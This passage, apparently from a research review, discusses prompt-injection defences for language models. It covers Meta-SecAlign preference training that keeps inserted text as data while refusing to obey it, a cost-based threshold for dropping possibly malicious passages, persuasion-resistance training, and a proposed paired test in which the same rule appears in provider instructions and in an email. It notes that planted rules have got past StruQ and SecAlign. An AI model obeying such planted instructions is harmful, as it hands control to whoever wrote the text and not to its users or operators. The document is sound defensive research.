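| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 |

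None of the 48 configurations did very well on both measures. The high thinking setting improved security by an average of 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by only 0.9, so it mostly made models less obedient without making them ignore more of the text.

The fidelity score overstates the undefended Llama's performance, because it counts a response as faithful if it includes the inserted text, even when the model also obeys that text. Meta-SecAlign raised the share of responses that correctly included the text from 57.1% to 70.1%. The training therefore corrected many responses in which the model would have obeyed the text, but it also made the model omit text more often in other cases.

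A small change in what the training rewarded also recovered most of the lost fidelity. Hermon and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model another round of direct preference optimization. This time, they ranked responses that used the inserted text as data above those that ignored it, and ranked those that obeyed it last. They then tested the model on editing, which they had left out of the training. The share of edits that kept the inserted text rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the share that dropped it fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. Obedience fell from 1.1% to 0.7%, so the defence did not weaken, at least against the fixed insertions in this test.

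Some uncertainty will remain when a model cannot tell whether a passage is malicious. Hermon and colleagues calculate when it should drop such a passage. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the passage is malicious, dropping it is better when

$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\mathrm{fid}}}{C_{\mathrm{fid}}+C_{\mathrm{sec}}}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{fid}}$ is the cost of losing a harmless passage and $C_{\mathrm{sec}}$ is the cost of being hijacked. For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might cost 99 times as much as a lost sentence, so it should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. For a translator with the opposite costs, the threshold is 99%. Better training can make fewer passages ambiguous, but it can't set one threshold that suits both jobs.

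Factual claims pose a similar problem, since a model that never changes its answer cannot be misled but cannot be corrected either. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares training a model to resist false arguments, to accept good ones, or to do both. Training only to resist lowered the rate at which models adopted misinformation by an average of 45.7 percentage points. Training to do both also lowered it, while training only to accept raised it. In a test where half of the arguments pushed towards the right answer and half away from it, one model trained only to accept was right 62.6% of the time when pushed towards the right answer and 20.9% when pushed away. A test with only false arguments would not show how well a model accepts good ones.

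GASP has not been tested this way. All the text that the polluter inserted during training was meant to mislead, so the solver could have earned its reward by rejecting any inserted text. Repeating Li and Goyal's experiment on a GASP model, with correct openings from a stronger model, would show whether it still uses correct text that it is given.

A balanced test of the spam filter would put the same rule about links in the provider's instructions in one case and in an email in the other. A filter that obeys every rule would fail half of this test, as would one that ignores every rule. The experiments on GASP, IH-Challenge, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD contain no such pairs, and planted rules have already got past StruQ and SecAlign. Training on these pairs would directly test whether a model can learn to reject planted rules while still following its provider's.
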